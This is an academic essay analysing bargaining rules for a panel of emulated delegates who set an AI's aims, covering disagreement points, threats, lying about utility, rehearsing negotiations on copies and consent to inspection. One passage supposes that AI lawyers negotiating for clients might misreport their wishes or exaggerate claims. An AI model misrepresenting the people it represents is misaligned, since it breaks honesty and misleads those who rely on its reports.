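In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults a series of questions about proposals from a local health department. Each question asked which of three proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. In one question, a proposal saved one group $1 a visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved each group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of benefits, but the second has the larger product.

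Moore and colleagues divided the participants into four conditions of 102 people each. Three saw charts that illustrated the sum, the product or both, and the fourth saw only the numbers. In the main set of questions on which the two rules disagreed, each condition gave 216 answers:

| | With charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the proposal with the larger product | 67% to 76% | 54% |
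| Chose the proposal with the larger sum | 11% to 18% | 17% |

Even participants whose chart illustrated the sum mostly chose the proposal favoured by the product. A preregistered version of the study with more varied numbers and no charts showed the same trend. The product also matched participants' choices better than a rule that maximised the smallest benefit, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality wherever the two disagreed. But the participants without charts may not have followed the task well. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, they picked it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

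The study doesn't show that people reject adding utilities. Moore and colleagues treated the dollars, days and years as if they were utilities. If participants thought that the first $51 would help a group much more than the next $50, they could have added up the benefits and still chosen $51 for everybody. The researchers also asked for a compromise, a word that may suggest giving every group something. People might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

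The set-up also differed from Ada and Ben's problem. All the groups were the same size, so no majority could outweigh a minority. Their benefits came in the same units, so nobody had to compare different people's scales. The participants judged the proposals as outsiders, whereas emulated delegates would choose between their own causes.

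## What counts as failing to agree

The Nash rule requires a panel to know what happens if talks fail, whereas adding up the delegates' utilities does not. That outcome, called the disagreement point, limits which deals the delegates will accept. It also affects their bargaining power because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that gains little from agreement is in a stronger position.

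*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines failure to agree among people in the usual way, as each person falling back on her own outside option. If a firm and a union don't agree, for example, the workers strike or find other jobs. Moral theories have no outside options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there isn't obviously any fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The philosopher therefore has to pick a disagreement point, and can pick whichever one makes the bargaining rule give sensible advice.

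Emulated people can really fail to agree, but they have no outside options of their own, since none of them can take a quarter of the AI and leave. The operators decide what then happens to the 100 units. They might switch the panel off, leave the world as it is, draw lots, or do nothing while somebody else releases an AI that is indifferent to human values. Their choice influences the bargain before any delegate speaks.

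If the delegates bargain freely, the outcome depends on what they expect to happen if they fail to agree. An operator who tells them that failure will bring disaster must then either be willing to carry it out or be deceiving them. If the operators instead apply the formula as arbitrators, they can use a hypothetical disagreement point, but they have to defend it as fair.

### How the candidates treat Ada and Ben

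The table below applies the Nash rule to the running example with each of six disagreement points. The last two columns show how many of the 100 units go to Ada's cause, first if the two outlooks have equal weight and then if the four delegates have equal weight.

| If talks fail | Utility for Ada's side and for Ben | Outlooks equal | Delegates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause gets anything | 0 and 0 | 50 | 75 |
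| Each cause gets 16 units | 4 and 4 | 50 | 65 |
| Ben's cause gets 25 units, Ada's none | 0 and 5 | 29 | 48 |
| A random delegate decides alone | 7.5 and 2.5 | 77 | 85 |
| Ben's cause collapses | 0 and −10 | 75 | 94 |
| Both sides suffer a disaster | −100 and −100 | 50 | 89 |

*Doing nothing* is neutral in the first row, where both causes start from zero, but in practice the existing world suits some people better than others. In the third row, Ben's cause already gets 25 units without any agreement, so he has little to gain from a deal and ends up with 52 units despite being one delegate in four. Even an equal minimum favors Ben. If each cause gets 16 units when talks fail, his final share rises from 25 to about 35, because the guarantee replaces a larger part of his gain than of Ada's.

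Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention a variant in which the person does whatever is best apart from moral considerations. For a panel, the nearest equivalent might be whatever the operators would have done with the AI for commercial reasons. That would favour delegates whose values fit the operators' commercial aims.

*Each delegate's worst outcome* leaves the operators less discretion, because it follows from the list of options. In the original example it is zero for both sides. But suppose the AI could also wreck Ben's cause, which would be worth −10 to him and wouldn't benefit Ada's. Listing that option would cut Ben's share from 25 units to about 6, even though nobody would propose it.

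For the rat experiment, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using each delegate's worst efficient outcome as the disagreement point, which solves this particular problem. However, if wrecking Ben's cause helped Ada's even slightly more than giving her all 100 units would, wrecking it would be efficient, and his disagreement point would drop again. Both versions favour delegates whom none of the options would hurt badly.

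A *random dictator* favours large groups and anyone who would do fairly well whoever won the draw. It is bad for a delegate whom others would harm if they had the power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that it is well defined only if every party has a single favourite option, or if the others don't care which of its favourites a party picks. For instance, if Ada's delegates had no use for more than 60 units, Ben's disagreement point would depend on whether they would let him have the other 40.

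The lottery can also leave the delegates with nothing to bargain over, as it does when their utilities are linear. The same happens in the running example if each delegate keeps 25 units when talks fail. One attempt to use the Nash rule to divide a charity budget had this problem because, by each worldview's standards, spending its own share was better than any compromise.

*The worst that others could inflict* is known in game theory as the maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee herself while everybody else tries to hurt her. For a panel, this depends on what the delegates could make the AI do. If any three of them could direct it, Ada's side could guarantee itself all 100 units and Ben could guarantee himself nothing, so there would be no bargain.

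Supporters of this baseline argue that nobody can end up with less than she could have secured anyway. They also expect people to accept a wider range of compromises if they start from something bad. But it seems perverse for a fair procedure to begin by imagining everyone else persecuting each delegate in turn. The baseline also rewards the ability to do harm, which gives people a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting their opponents. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* warns of the same problem with a related rule.

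### Counting Ada's majority twice

The random dictator has another problem when delegates have unequal weights. Three of the four delegates support Ada's cause, so it wins the lottery three times out of four, and the disagreement point already reflects her majority. With equal exponents in the Nash formula, her cause gets about 77 units, close to the 75 it gets when failure leaves both sides with nothing and the exponents are three quarters and one quarter.

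If the panel uses the lottery and also weights the exponents, it counts the majority twice, and Ada's cause gets about 85 units and Ben's about 15. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula always uses credences as exponents, so combining it with the random dictator also counts the majority twice. The lottery still affects the result without the exponents. Under the unweighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ada's cause gets 50 units if everyone gets nothing when the panel fails to agree, and about 76 if the panel falls back on the lottery.

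Someone could defend the 85 units, since the formula gives that answer if the panel would really hold the lottery and each of the four people's gains should count equally. Ben would still be better off than under the lottery, which is worth only 6.25 guaranteed units to him. But if the panel adopted weights of three quarters and one quarter to give Ben a quarter of the influence, it would not have done so. It could instead let the numbers affect only the lottery or only the exponents.

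### Everyone's death as the disagreement point

The proposal to build every person a private utopia relies on a bargain among all of an AI's users, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. The reasoning is that if people don't build an AI that shares their values, they will end up with one that doesn't, and it will kill them. The bargain must therefore give each user an outcome at least as good as death.

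That is a weak guarantee, and starting so low also removes much of the protection the Nash rule usually gives minorities. In the last row of the table, both sides dread failing to agree far more than they care about how to divide the resources. Any deal is then an enormous gain for both, and moving a few units hardly changes either gain in percentage terms. The rule therefore behaves almost like a weighted sum, which would give Ada's cause 90 units. If utilities were linear, her cause would get all 100 once both sides considered death at least 50 units worse than getting nothing.

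The Nash rule may also fail to protect someone whom many people hate. Suppose a million people each have a utopia worth 1 to them, with death worth 0. One infamous man could also have a utopia worth 1 to him, but each of the others would gain up to 0.0001 from seeing him deprived of it. The product of everyone's utilities is largest when he keeps only about 1% of that value. Each person gains very little from his loss, but a million such gains together raise the product more than his loss lowers it.

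The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution protects him much better because, however many enemies he has, it gives everyone as nearly as possible the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In this example he would keep about 99.99% of his utopia. But the rule is vulnerable to people with enormous possible gains. If just one person valued his suffering ten times as much as her own utopia, his share would fall to about 52%.

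The two-round bargain is meant to prevent this under either rule. In the first round, failing to agree means everyone dies, and people's wishes about one another's experiences are treated as already satisfied. The AI does this by replacing each person's utility u with the maximum of u(x, x′, y) over x′, where x is what she experiences, x′ is what everyone else experiences and y is everything that no user observes directly. The infamous man therefore gets his whole utopia in this round. The second round uses the original utilities, but no deal can leave him worse off than the first round did. People's wishes about one another still count, but people have to satisfy them through exchange. For example, if two people's utopias each contain something that disgusts the other person but hardly matters to the owner, both would agree to remove those things.

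The method assumes that the AI can hold one person's experiences fixed while imagining any experiences for the others. Suppose one of Ada's delegates wants to live through every detail of the suffering of a copy of Ben, so that her experiences include the copy's. If the AI lets her decide what the copy goes through, its suffering becomes part of the disagreement point for the second round, and Ben can't change it without her agreement. If the AI treats the copy as a person with wishes of its own, she may live through Ben's favourite daydream instead of the suffering she expected.

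A defender of the method hopes that a better mathematical theory will exclude other people's minds from what a user can wish for. Almost any sight would then satisfy the delegate, because her utility could not distinguish a real copy of Ben from something else. Critics reply that she might get around this by asking for an experience with strong evidence that it is really Ben's. Operators of a panel have a simpler solution, because they control the brain data and could enforce a ban on running copies without consent. But they would then be imposing the ban on the bargain instead of reaching it through bargaining.

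### Delegates who prefer failure

Some people might prefer everyone's death to any available future, perhaps because they think no amount of happiness can justify suffering. If one of them is a party to the bargain and the disagreement point is everyone's death, that person will prefer failure to every deal. A rule that never leaves anyone below the disagreement point must then choose death, even if billions of others want to live. Any other disagreement point has the same problem if some delegate prefers it to every deal on offer.

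A delegate who can at best break even is easier to handle. Her gain is zero in every acceptable deal, so the Nash product is zero for all of them and can't be used to rank them. The panel can keep her at her disagreement point and maximise the product of the others' gains.

The obvious remedy for a true spoiler is to exclude her. But with many users, excluding any of several different groups might make agreement possible, and it is hard to find a principled way to choose among them. Excluding everybody who would sometimes prefer death could also remove altruists who worry about futures full of suffering. A milder option is to treat a spoiler's wishes about the whole unobserved world as already satisfied, as the first round does with wishes about other people's experiences. This can't apply to everyone, because then nobody's wishes would determine what happens there.

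Another suggestion is to have no fixed disagreement point. To find a delegate's disagreement utility, the panel leaves out each member in turn, including her, and works out what the remaining members would choose. Her disagreement utility is the lowest she gets in any of these cases. The smaller panels use the same method, down to a panel of one, whose only member gets what she wants. Suppose three people want only to stay alive, and a fourth wants as few people as possible to exist. If the disagreement point were everyone's death, the fourth person would block every deal. Under this method, each of the other three survives with a probability of three quarters. If a million people wanted to stay alive instead of three, each would have about a one in a million chance of dying.

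Critics object to a calculation that removes real people, even hypothetically. The AI could instead keep a person in the calculation but ignore his preferences, but then the others might want to do something worse to him than kill him.

The method also leaves ordinary dissenters with very little. If it is applied to the running example by leaving out preferences, Ada and Ben would split the resources equally if they were alone. With two delegates on Ada's side, her cause would get about 89 units, and with three it would get about 98, leaving less than 2 for Ben's. Ben's disagreement utility is always zero, because a panel without him would give his cause nothing. Each of Ada's delegates starts from what their cause would get with one fewer delegate, which is at least half of the resources, so Ada's majority again counts twice.

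### When a tiny minority wins outright

A delegate who minds failure much less than the others do can benefit from the possibility of it, even without preferring failure to agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this lets an improbable moral theory win completely under the Nash rule, and their condition also applies to a panel making a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose Ada's side wants to forbid anyone to alter the AI later, and Ben wants to allow it. The panel can choose either option or a lottery between them. Ben's option wins outright if

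p_B / p_A > (L_A / G_A) × (G_B / L_B)

where p is a side's weight, L is how much better its own option is for it than the other side's, and G is how much better Ben's option is for it than failure.

Suppose each side values getting its way at 1 and losing at 0, and Ben also values failure to agree at 0. If Ada's side values failure at 0 too, the Nash rule gives Ben's option a 25% chance. If Ada's side values failure at −1, his chance rises to 50%, and at −2 it is 75%. At −3 his option is certain to win. For a delegate with only 1% of the weight to be certain of winning, everyone else would have to value failure at −99.

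Ben has no such advantage if he dreads failure as much as Ada's side does, and the condition then never holds, however terrible failure would be. The advantage depends on the difference in dread, which can also affect how the panel divides resources. Suppose everyone will die if talks fail, and Ada's delegates consider this 100 points worse than getting nothing, while Ben considers it no worse. Ada's cause would get only about 7 of the 100 units, although three of the four delegates support it.

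Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether their condition holds in the real cases where fanaticism is a concern, since that depends partly on which disagreement point one chooses. The operators of a panel could prevent the condition from holding by making failure to agree no worse for any delegate than losing outright, but only if they control what happens after the talks. If a competitor is about to release a dangerous AI, the delegate who fears it least will have the advantage whatever the operators arrange.

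## Threats and false reports

Nash's first theory of bargaining excluded threats and assumed that the parties knew each other's preferences, so they could not deceive each other about them. Delegates on a panel might be able to make both threats and false reports. A threat is a commitment to do harm if talks fail, made to obtain better terms. A false report is a lie about how much one values the possible outcomes. Under most bargaining rules, either can raise a delegate's share.

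### Committing to a threat before the talks

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to parties who can hurt each other. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. The two then bargain as before, with the result of carrying out both commitments as the disagreement point. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten, who called these variable threats. With fixed threats, the situation alone determines what happens if talks fail.

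Suppose Ada and Ben bargain alone over the 100 units, and that each values every unit equally and can hand units to the other, so resources work like money. If they fail to agree, Ada's cause gets 60 units, Ben's gets 20, and the other 20 go to waste. A deal would save those 20 units. Nash's rule splits the saving equally, so Ada gets 70 and Ben gets 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that both rules maximise the total and split the gain equally when the parties can pay each other in something both value at a constant rate.

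Before the talks, Ben commits to sabotage that would leave each cause with 10 units if the talks fail. A deal would now save 80 units. Each side gets half of that on top of its 10, so the split becomes 50 to 50. The commitment gains Ben 20 units, even though it makes his own fallback worse.

This works because each side gets half of the total plus half of its lead, which is its fallback minus the other side's. Ada's lead was originally 40. The sabotage would lower Ben's fallback by 10 units and Ada's by 50, reducing her lead to zero.

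Ada might also be able to make a threat, by committing to retaliation that would leave her with 5 units and Ben with nothing. Her lead if the talks fail would then be 5 units, and the agreed split would be 52.5 to 47.5. She would have made failure worse for herself to get a slightly better deal. If the talks broke down, 95 of the 100 units would be lost, compared with 20 before either made a threat. As long as they agree, neither threat is carried out, but the threats still move 17.5 units from Ada to Ben. The philosopher John Rawls thought a fair agreement should not reflect this kind of advantage.

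### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai show that all the major theories of variable threats give the same answer for two parties with transferable payoffs. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. A party's CoCo value is half of the largest total the two could achieve together, plus half of the lead it could secure if both cared only about finishing ahead.

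Their example is two hot-dog sellers who must each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits are:

| | Second seller at the airport | Second seller at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First seller at the airport | $20 and $40 | $40 and $200 |
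| First seller at the beach | $100 and $80 | $50 and $100 |

The sellers earn the largest total, $240, when the first is at the airport and the second is at the beach. An equal split would give each $120. If each wanted only to finish ahead, both would go to the beach, where the second would earn $50 more than the first. Half of that lead is $25, so the CoCo values are $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. To reach these values, the first goes to the airport, the second goes to the beach, and the second pays the first $55.

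This seems reasonable, partly because both sellers in the hypothetical contest would go to the beach even if each cared only about profit. But the formula also rewards pure malice. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, points out that someone who finds a way to hurt an opponent, without gaining or losing anything herself, can demand half of what the victim would pay to avoid it. For example, she can demand $500 to refrain from a harm that the victim would pay $1,000 to prevent.

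Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies six conditions, so anyone who dislikes this result must reject at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the condition that extra options can never leave a party worse off. The proof uses this condition roughly as follows. If Ben's only action were his threat, Ada would rather agree to the CoCo split than face it. Giving Ben back his other options can't lower his payoff, so he must still get at least his CoCo share. The same reasoning applies to Ada, so the CoCo split is the only possible outcome.

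Diffractor objects that paying somebody who can't avoid doing harm doesn't commit one to paying somebody who could stop. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can start demanding that she swerve, so the extra option makes her worse off.

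The CoCo formula covers only two parties. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) extends the same idea to larger groups. One of its axioms is that everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat. Four delegates dividing 100 units of transferable payoff would then get 25 each, but the shares can differ if some delegates can threaten the others.

### Rules that reward threats less

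Diffractor suggests using a fallback that each side would want to carry out. Neither should be able to do better by acting differently, given what the other does if there is no deal. Ben's sabotage fails this test because he would get 10 units with it and 20 without it. Ada's retaliation also fails, so the fallback returns to 60 and 20, and the split to 70 and 30.

The two sides may use a shared random signal to coordinate their fallback, which makes it what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. Diffractor prefers this version partly because computers can find such equilibria quickly. This version assumes that parties who have just failed to agree can still coordinate, but that is no stronger than assuming they could carry out a joint plan.

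Diffractor presents the idea as unfinished. A situation can have many such equilibria, some much better for one side, and the proposal doesn't specify which to use. With more than two parties, it also requires working out what each group could achieve alone, which depends on whether everyone outside the group cooperates, splits into factions or fights.

One objection to the proposal is that agents who choose their policies in advance have good reason to adopt a threatening one, so it is a mistake to treat extreme threats as bluffs. Another is that the test gives people a reason to change their preferences before the talks, which for an emulated person might take only an edit. If Ben came to enjoy sabotage enough to make up for the 10 units he loses by it, he would want to do it, and the test would count it as a legitimate fallback.

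A later proposal, the ROSE value, also drops the condition about extra options but adds one about threats. If every party is given buttons that destroy the other parties' payoffs without lowering the payoff of whoever presses them, the result of the bargain must stay the same, however much damage the buttons can do.

Suppose only Ben can act, and Ada can only pay him. If he acts, he would gain 10 units and Ada would lose 100. Under the CoCo formula, she would pay him 55 units not to act. Under the ROSE value, she would pay 10, which compensates him for what he gives up but doesn't reward him for how much he could hurt her. When both can act, the ROSE value averages the result when Ben takes the initiative and the result when Ada does.

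The drawback is that it can be hard to distinguish a threat from a refusal to help. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, she pays him a penny, because he has no use for the loaf himself. If he demanded more, he would in effect be threatening to destroy it. Even if he agreed a price before buying $1 of ingredients, he would get only $1.01. A delegate who could help the others a great deal with little sacrifice would likewise get little in return.

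The ROSE value also has technical gaps. It is proven to be the only threat-resistant answer when just one party can act, but there is no such proof for the general case. The condition about buttons covers unconditional harm, but conditional threats are harder to exclude, because "I will hurt you unless you do this" and "I will treat you better if you do this" can describe the same offer, depending on what counts as normal treatment. When the parties cannot pay each other money, as on a panel whose utilities are not linear, there can be several ROSE values. The parties then have to bargain again over which one to use, though each round may leave less in dispute.

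### Refusing to pay, and fixing the fallback in advance

Delegates could also keep the bargaining rule and adopt a policy of never rewarding threats. If Ada is certain to refuse, Ben has no reason to commit to sabotage, which would leave him with 10 units instead of 30. But he may not believe her, or he may commit before he learns of her policy.

In the example, if Ben always threatens people who give in, Ada gets 50 units by giving in. By refusing, she gets 70 if that deters him and 10 if it doesn't. Refusing is better on average only if the chance that he threatens her anyway is below one in three. That chance must be even lower if the threatened harm is greater, so a policy of refusing is most dangerous against the threats that people most want to deter.

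A softer policy is to refuse just often enough that nobody gains by making an unfair demand. Suppose Ada thinks a fair split is 70 units for her and 30 for Ben, but Ben demands 50 and threatens the same sabotage. If she accepts slightly less than half the time, he can expect slightly less than 30 units on average, so he would do better to accept her terms. If he demands only 35, she can accept almost 80% of the time. Two people who honestly disagree a little about what is fair would then usually reach a deal, though when they don't, the sabotage happens and both lose.

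The operators could prevent delegates from influencing the disagreement point by fixing it before the talks, using one of the candidate definitions of failure to agree. If the rule sets the value of failure at 60 units for Ada and 20 for Ben, the split is 70 to 30 whatever either of them vows to do. But delegates who know how much the disagreement point affects their shares will fight beforehand over the rule that defines it.

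The operators also need enough control to enforce the rule. If Ben could still sabotage both causes after bargaining failed, Ada would be giving up a certain 50 units for a fallback that is supposed to be 60 but might turn out to be 10. On an emulated panel, the operators could probably block threats that a delegate would have to carry out through the AI. They would have less control over outside supporters who threatened to attack the data centre unless Ben's cause did well.

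### Lying about utility

Kalai and Kalai's theory allows for some private knowledge, such as one hot-dog seller's better weather forecast, because everybody can check the weather afterwards. It excludes knowledge that may stay private forever, such as how much satisfaction someone gets from owning a work of art. How much Ben values another unit for his cause may also stay private forever.

Crawford and Varian analyse this kind of lying in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). Two people divide a single good by Nash's rule, and each reports a utility function. Both are known to want more of the good, so they can lie only about how quickly their returns diminish. Since the rule favours whoever seems less averse to risk, each does best to claim that returns don't diminish at all, whatever the other reports. If both do so and have equal weights, they split the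 good equally.

In the running example, Ada's outlook has three quarters of the weight, both sides have square-root utilities, and the disagreement point is zero. The table shows how many units Ada's and Ben's causes get under the weighted Nash rule:

| | Ben reports truthfully | Ben claims linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's side reports truthfully | 75 and 25 | 60 and 40 |
| Ada's side claims linear utility | 86 and 14 | 75 and 25 |

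If only Ben lies, his share rises from 25 to 40 units. Ada's delegates then have a reason to lie too, and if they do, the split returns to 75 and 25. A side that reports honestly while the other lies loses 11 to 15 units.

The lies can do damage even though they seem to cancel out. If both reported utilities are linear, the rule ranks a 75 to 25 split no higher than a lottery with a 75% chance of giving everything to Ada's cause and a 25% chance of giving everything to Ben's. Both sides actually much prefer the split, but because they lied, neither can explain why it cares which option the panel chooses.

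The lies also don't always cancel out. Under the weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ben gets 10 units if both sides report honestly, about 28 if he alone claims linear utility, and 25 if both sides do. When Ben lies, Ada's delegates do slightly better by lying too, so both sides lie and the panel ends up with a split quite different from the one its rule was meant to produce.

If the panel switched to a weighted sum, it would discourage Ben from claiming linear utility but encourage a different lie. With weights of 3 to 1, claiming linear utility on the same scale from 0 to 10 would lose him even the 10 units he would have received by being honest. He would do better to pretend that his needs were modest but urgent. If he claimed that 48 units would satisfy him completely and that each one mattered equally, he could get all 48.

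Lying can be less harmful when there are several things to divide. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people dividing several goods under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. If both people can misreport their utilities, one equilibrium is a division they could have reached by trading in a market with equal incomes. This resembles giving delegates equal shares and letting them trade.

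Another response is to ask delegates for less information. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), Gupta, Murthy and colleagues proposed a procedure in which a mediator never learns how much anyone values an outcome. The mediator starts with a provisional plan, learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change it, and adjusts it accordingly. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the parties' preferences, the procedure approaches a point from which no small change would help everybody. They tested it on assigning positions in a formation and on choosing a portfolio of shares.

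Ben would gain nothing by claiming that his returns don't diminish, because the procedure ignores the size of utilities and his preferred direction is more units for his cause either way. In a simple division, Ada's delegates always want to move one way and Ben the other, so their answers contain no information about where to stop. With more issues to bargain over, the directions would be more informative, but delegates would also have more room to lie about them.

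### When claiming to prefer death pays

Delegates can also lie about how bad failure would be for them. Suppose failure would leave both causes with nothing, but Ben convinces the panel that it would be as good for him as getting 25 units. Under the Nash rule, his share would rise to 52, just as it would if his cause really had a fallback of 25 units and Ada's had none.

This matters especially for the proposal to give every person a private utopia through a bargain in which everyone dies if they fail to agree. One of its defenders suggests giving each person an AI lawyer to make the best possible case for them. People would then have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. The defender concedes that the resulting bargain would not be ideal, because the lawyers may still misreport their clients' wishes.

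A critic argues that the lawyers would claim that some acceptable outcomes are worse than death. The bargain must not leave anyone worse off than death would, so each such claim rules out some agreements, and a lawyer gains by ruling out those the client likes least. Suppose Ben's lawyer claims that anything below 40 units would be worse than death, and the lawyer for Ada's side says the same of anything below 70. No division of 100 units satisfies both claims, although both sides would have accepted a split of 75 and 25.

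Each lawyer therefore has to weigh a better deal against a higher risk that no deal is left. According to the critic, some risk of failure must remain, because otherwise nothing would discourage exaggeration. The lawyers also ignore the harm this risk does to other lawyers' clients, much as competitors in a race to build AI may ignore the dangers they create for others. Making failure less terrible than death wouldn't solve the problem, because lawyers who knew this would exaggerate more and talks would break down more often.

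The defender agrees that lawyers are not a very satisfactory solution and lists several others, each with its own difficulty:

- A less powerful AI could help to upload people's minds, and the powerful AI could then learn their values by inspecting the uploads.
- Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, but they might not catch people who deceive themselves.
- The AI could learn from evidence about people that predates any reason to mislead it, if enough such evidence exists.
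- The AI could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.
- A cleverer procedure might make honesty pay, but most known designs rely on money, and there are many proofs of what can't be done without it.

Inspecting uploads is a distant prospect for humanity as a whole, but a panel of emulated people would consist of nothing else.

### What emulation changes

Nash's 1953 model assumes that each side can bind itself to its threat. People often can't, because once the talks have failed, carrying out the threat would hurt them too and gain them nothing. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce find that this is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly. A panel that sets an AI's aims once has no later rounds, but emulated people might be able to bind themselves in other ways. Ben could have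 himself edited to want to carry out the sabotage. He could also let Ada's delegates run a copy of him and watch what it did after the talks failed.

Ada's delegates could use the same methods to prove that they would never give in, but this helps them only if Ben learns of it before he commits himself. If both sides bind themselves before learning of the other's commitment, the sabotage goes ahead even though everyone would have preferred to avoid it. Operators could reduce this danger by forbidding edits to a person once she knows that she may join the panel, and by preventing delegates from running copies of one another.

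The threat to run copies of Ben in misery shows how much the bargaining rule matters. Suppose Ben would give up 20 units to prevent it, and the threatener doesn't care either way. If units are transferable and linear, Ben would give the threatener 10 under the CoCo formula, and he might have to give more if the threat covered more copies. Under the ROSE value, the threatener would gain nothing from such a threat. But if the threatener didn't believe Ben would refuse and then carried out the threat, the copies would suffer for Ben's decision. A ban on such copies is safer than any bargaining policy, provided that whoever enforces it controls all of Ben's brain data.

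A saved copy of Ben would also let Ada's delegates rehearse the negotiation. Suppose the panel will hold a lottery weighted by votes if it can't agree. Ben would then prefer any guaranteed share above 6.25 units, but Ada's side doesn't know that figure. Her delegates could offer a copy of him 25 units, then reset it and offer half as much if it accepted or more if it refused. By halving the range each time, they could find his minimum to within one unit after six rehearsals. In the real talks, they would offer him 7 units and refuse to offer more.

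Ben has a partial defence, because he can't tell whether he is in a rehearsal. If he always refuses anything below 25 units, low offers will fail in every rehearsal. But he has to refuse them in the real talks too, and if Ada's side still won't move, he is left with the lottery.

Rehearsals might reveal how to influence a person, as well as their price. In Bradley and Saad's fictional example, the makers of an emulation named Emma repeatedly return her to earlier states to find out which suits each task. She does much routine office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. A negotiator with the same access to Ben could search for the mood in which he gave away most, or for the argument that worked best on him, whether or not it was a good one.

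Anyone who can read an opponent's mind without being read in return gains a similar advantage. Letting both sides inspect each other would remove the advantage, but each would also learn the worst terms the other would accept. A better option may be a neutral inspector who checks the delegates' reports and reveals only whether they are accurate.

Such an inspector might be able to test Ben's claim to have linear utility without decoding any brain activity. She could ask him to choose between a guaranteed 30 units for his cause and a coin toss for all 100. With his real square-root utility he prefers the 30 units, while someone with linear utility would prefer the toss. She could reset him and repeat the question with different amounts, so that he couldn't make his answers consistent by remembering earlier ones. But if Ben knows what the test is for, he can work out which answers support his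 lie. The test would be more reliable if he didn't know, or if the inspector used a copy saved before he had heard of the panel.

### Consent to inspection and resetting

The most reliable tests are therefore the hardest to get proper consent for. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about surveillance. Emma's makers want to know how she thinks and behaves when nobody is watching, so they usually don't tell her they are watching, which means she can't consent to it. They might later shape her so that she would agree if asked. Bradley and Saad consider such consent morally objectionable if it depends on earlier deception and brainwashing.

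A person could instead consent before her brain is scanned, when nobody can reset or edit her. She could read a list of the tests the operators might run and accept them without knowing when each would take place, much as athletes accept unannounced drug tests. Her consent would cover tests whose timing is secret, but not tests she hadn't been told about. It is also less clear that her earlier signature binds the emulation, who may find inspection far worse than she had imagined. If the emulation can withdraw consent, a delegate with something to hide will do so, but if she can't, the panel is relying on a promise made by someone in a very different situation.

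Consent given after the scan is easy to fake, because an operator can rerun the request until Ben agrees, just as with a negotiation. If Ben would refuse inspection nine times out of ten, an operator who asks up to 20 times has an 88% chance of getting a yes. Consent obtained after a reset should count for little unless an independent party can see a complete record of every run.

The other delegates could also put pressure on Ben by treating a refusal to be inspected as an admission that he had lied. To avoid this, the panel could require the same inspection of everyone and tell candidates about it before they are scanned. Anyone who objected could then decline to become a delegate without making others suspect a particular report. But the panel would lose people who care a lot about privacy, and might have no one to represent outsiders who feel the same way.

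Operators must also decide what to do with the copies after a rehearsal. Bradley and Saad think that a person might survive some kinds of memory erasure, but that deleting a whole copy destroys a person. On that view, using six separate copies to find the lowest offer Ben would accept, then deleting them, would destroy six people to save Ada's cause a few units. Storing the copies would avoid destroying anyone outright, but the operators would then hold six more people who had never agreed to be paused and might never run again.

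## How much say each delegate gets, and whether copies count

If an operator restarts one of Ben's stored copies, the panel has to decide whether the copy gets a vote. That depends on why anyone on the panel has a vote, which most bargaining rules don't address because they take the delegates' weights as given.

### Credence and standing

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty can easily decide how much say each delegate gets, because they weight each theory by a person's credence in it. If that person finds a flaw in a theory, it loses influence, and this wrongs nobody.

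People, unlike moral theories, should not be weighted by how likely the operators think they are to be right, because people need a vote most when those in charge disagree with them. Suppose the operators are 95% sure that Ada's outlook is right. With their credences as weights, the Nash rule would give Ben's cause 5 of the 100 units, while one vote per person would give it 25. If the operators chose the 5, they would have to tell Ben that his influence depends on how far they already agree with him.

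In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss John Rawls's account of this kind of standing. Rawls counts anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of what makes life good as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. They argue that neither capacity requires the ability to feel. A faithful emulation of an ordinary adult would presumably have both, so Ben would have a claim to be heard even if nobody could settle whether emulated people are conscious. Bradley and Saad start from interests instead. Emma, their fictional emulation, lives under legal and economic rules she has no say in, and she seems to have much the same interest in political participation as any other adult.

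Credence could still matter if the panel treated its delegates as advisers on a question with a right answer. Three people who arrived at Ada's outlook separately would then be better evidence for it than three copies of one person, because the copies would share the same mistakes. But the same reasoning supports giving extra votes to better judges, and somebody would have to decide who the better judges are.

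Even if everyone on the panel has standing, the panel could measure it in several ways. With square-root utilities and a disagreement point of zero, the weighted Nash rule divides the units in proportion to the weights, so the results are easy to compare:

- One vote per person gives Ada's cause 75 units and Ben's 25.
- One vote per outlook gives each cause 50.
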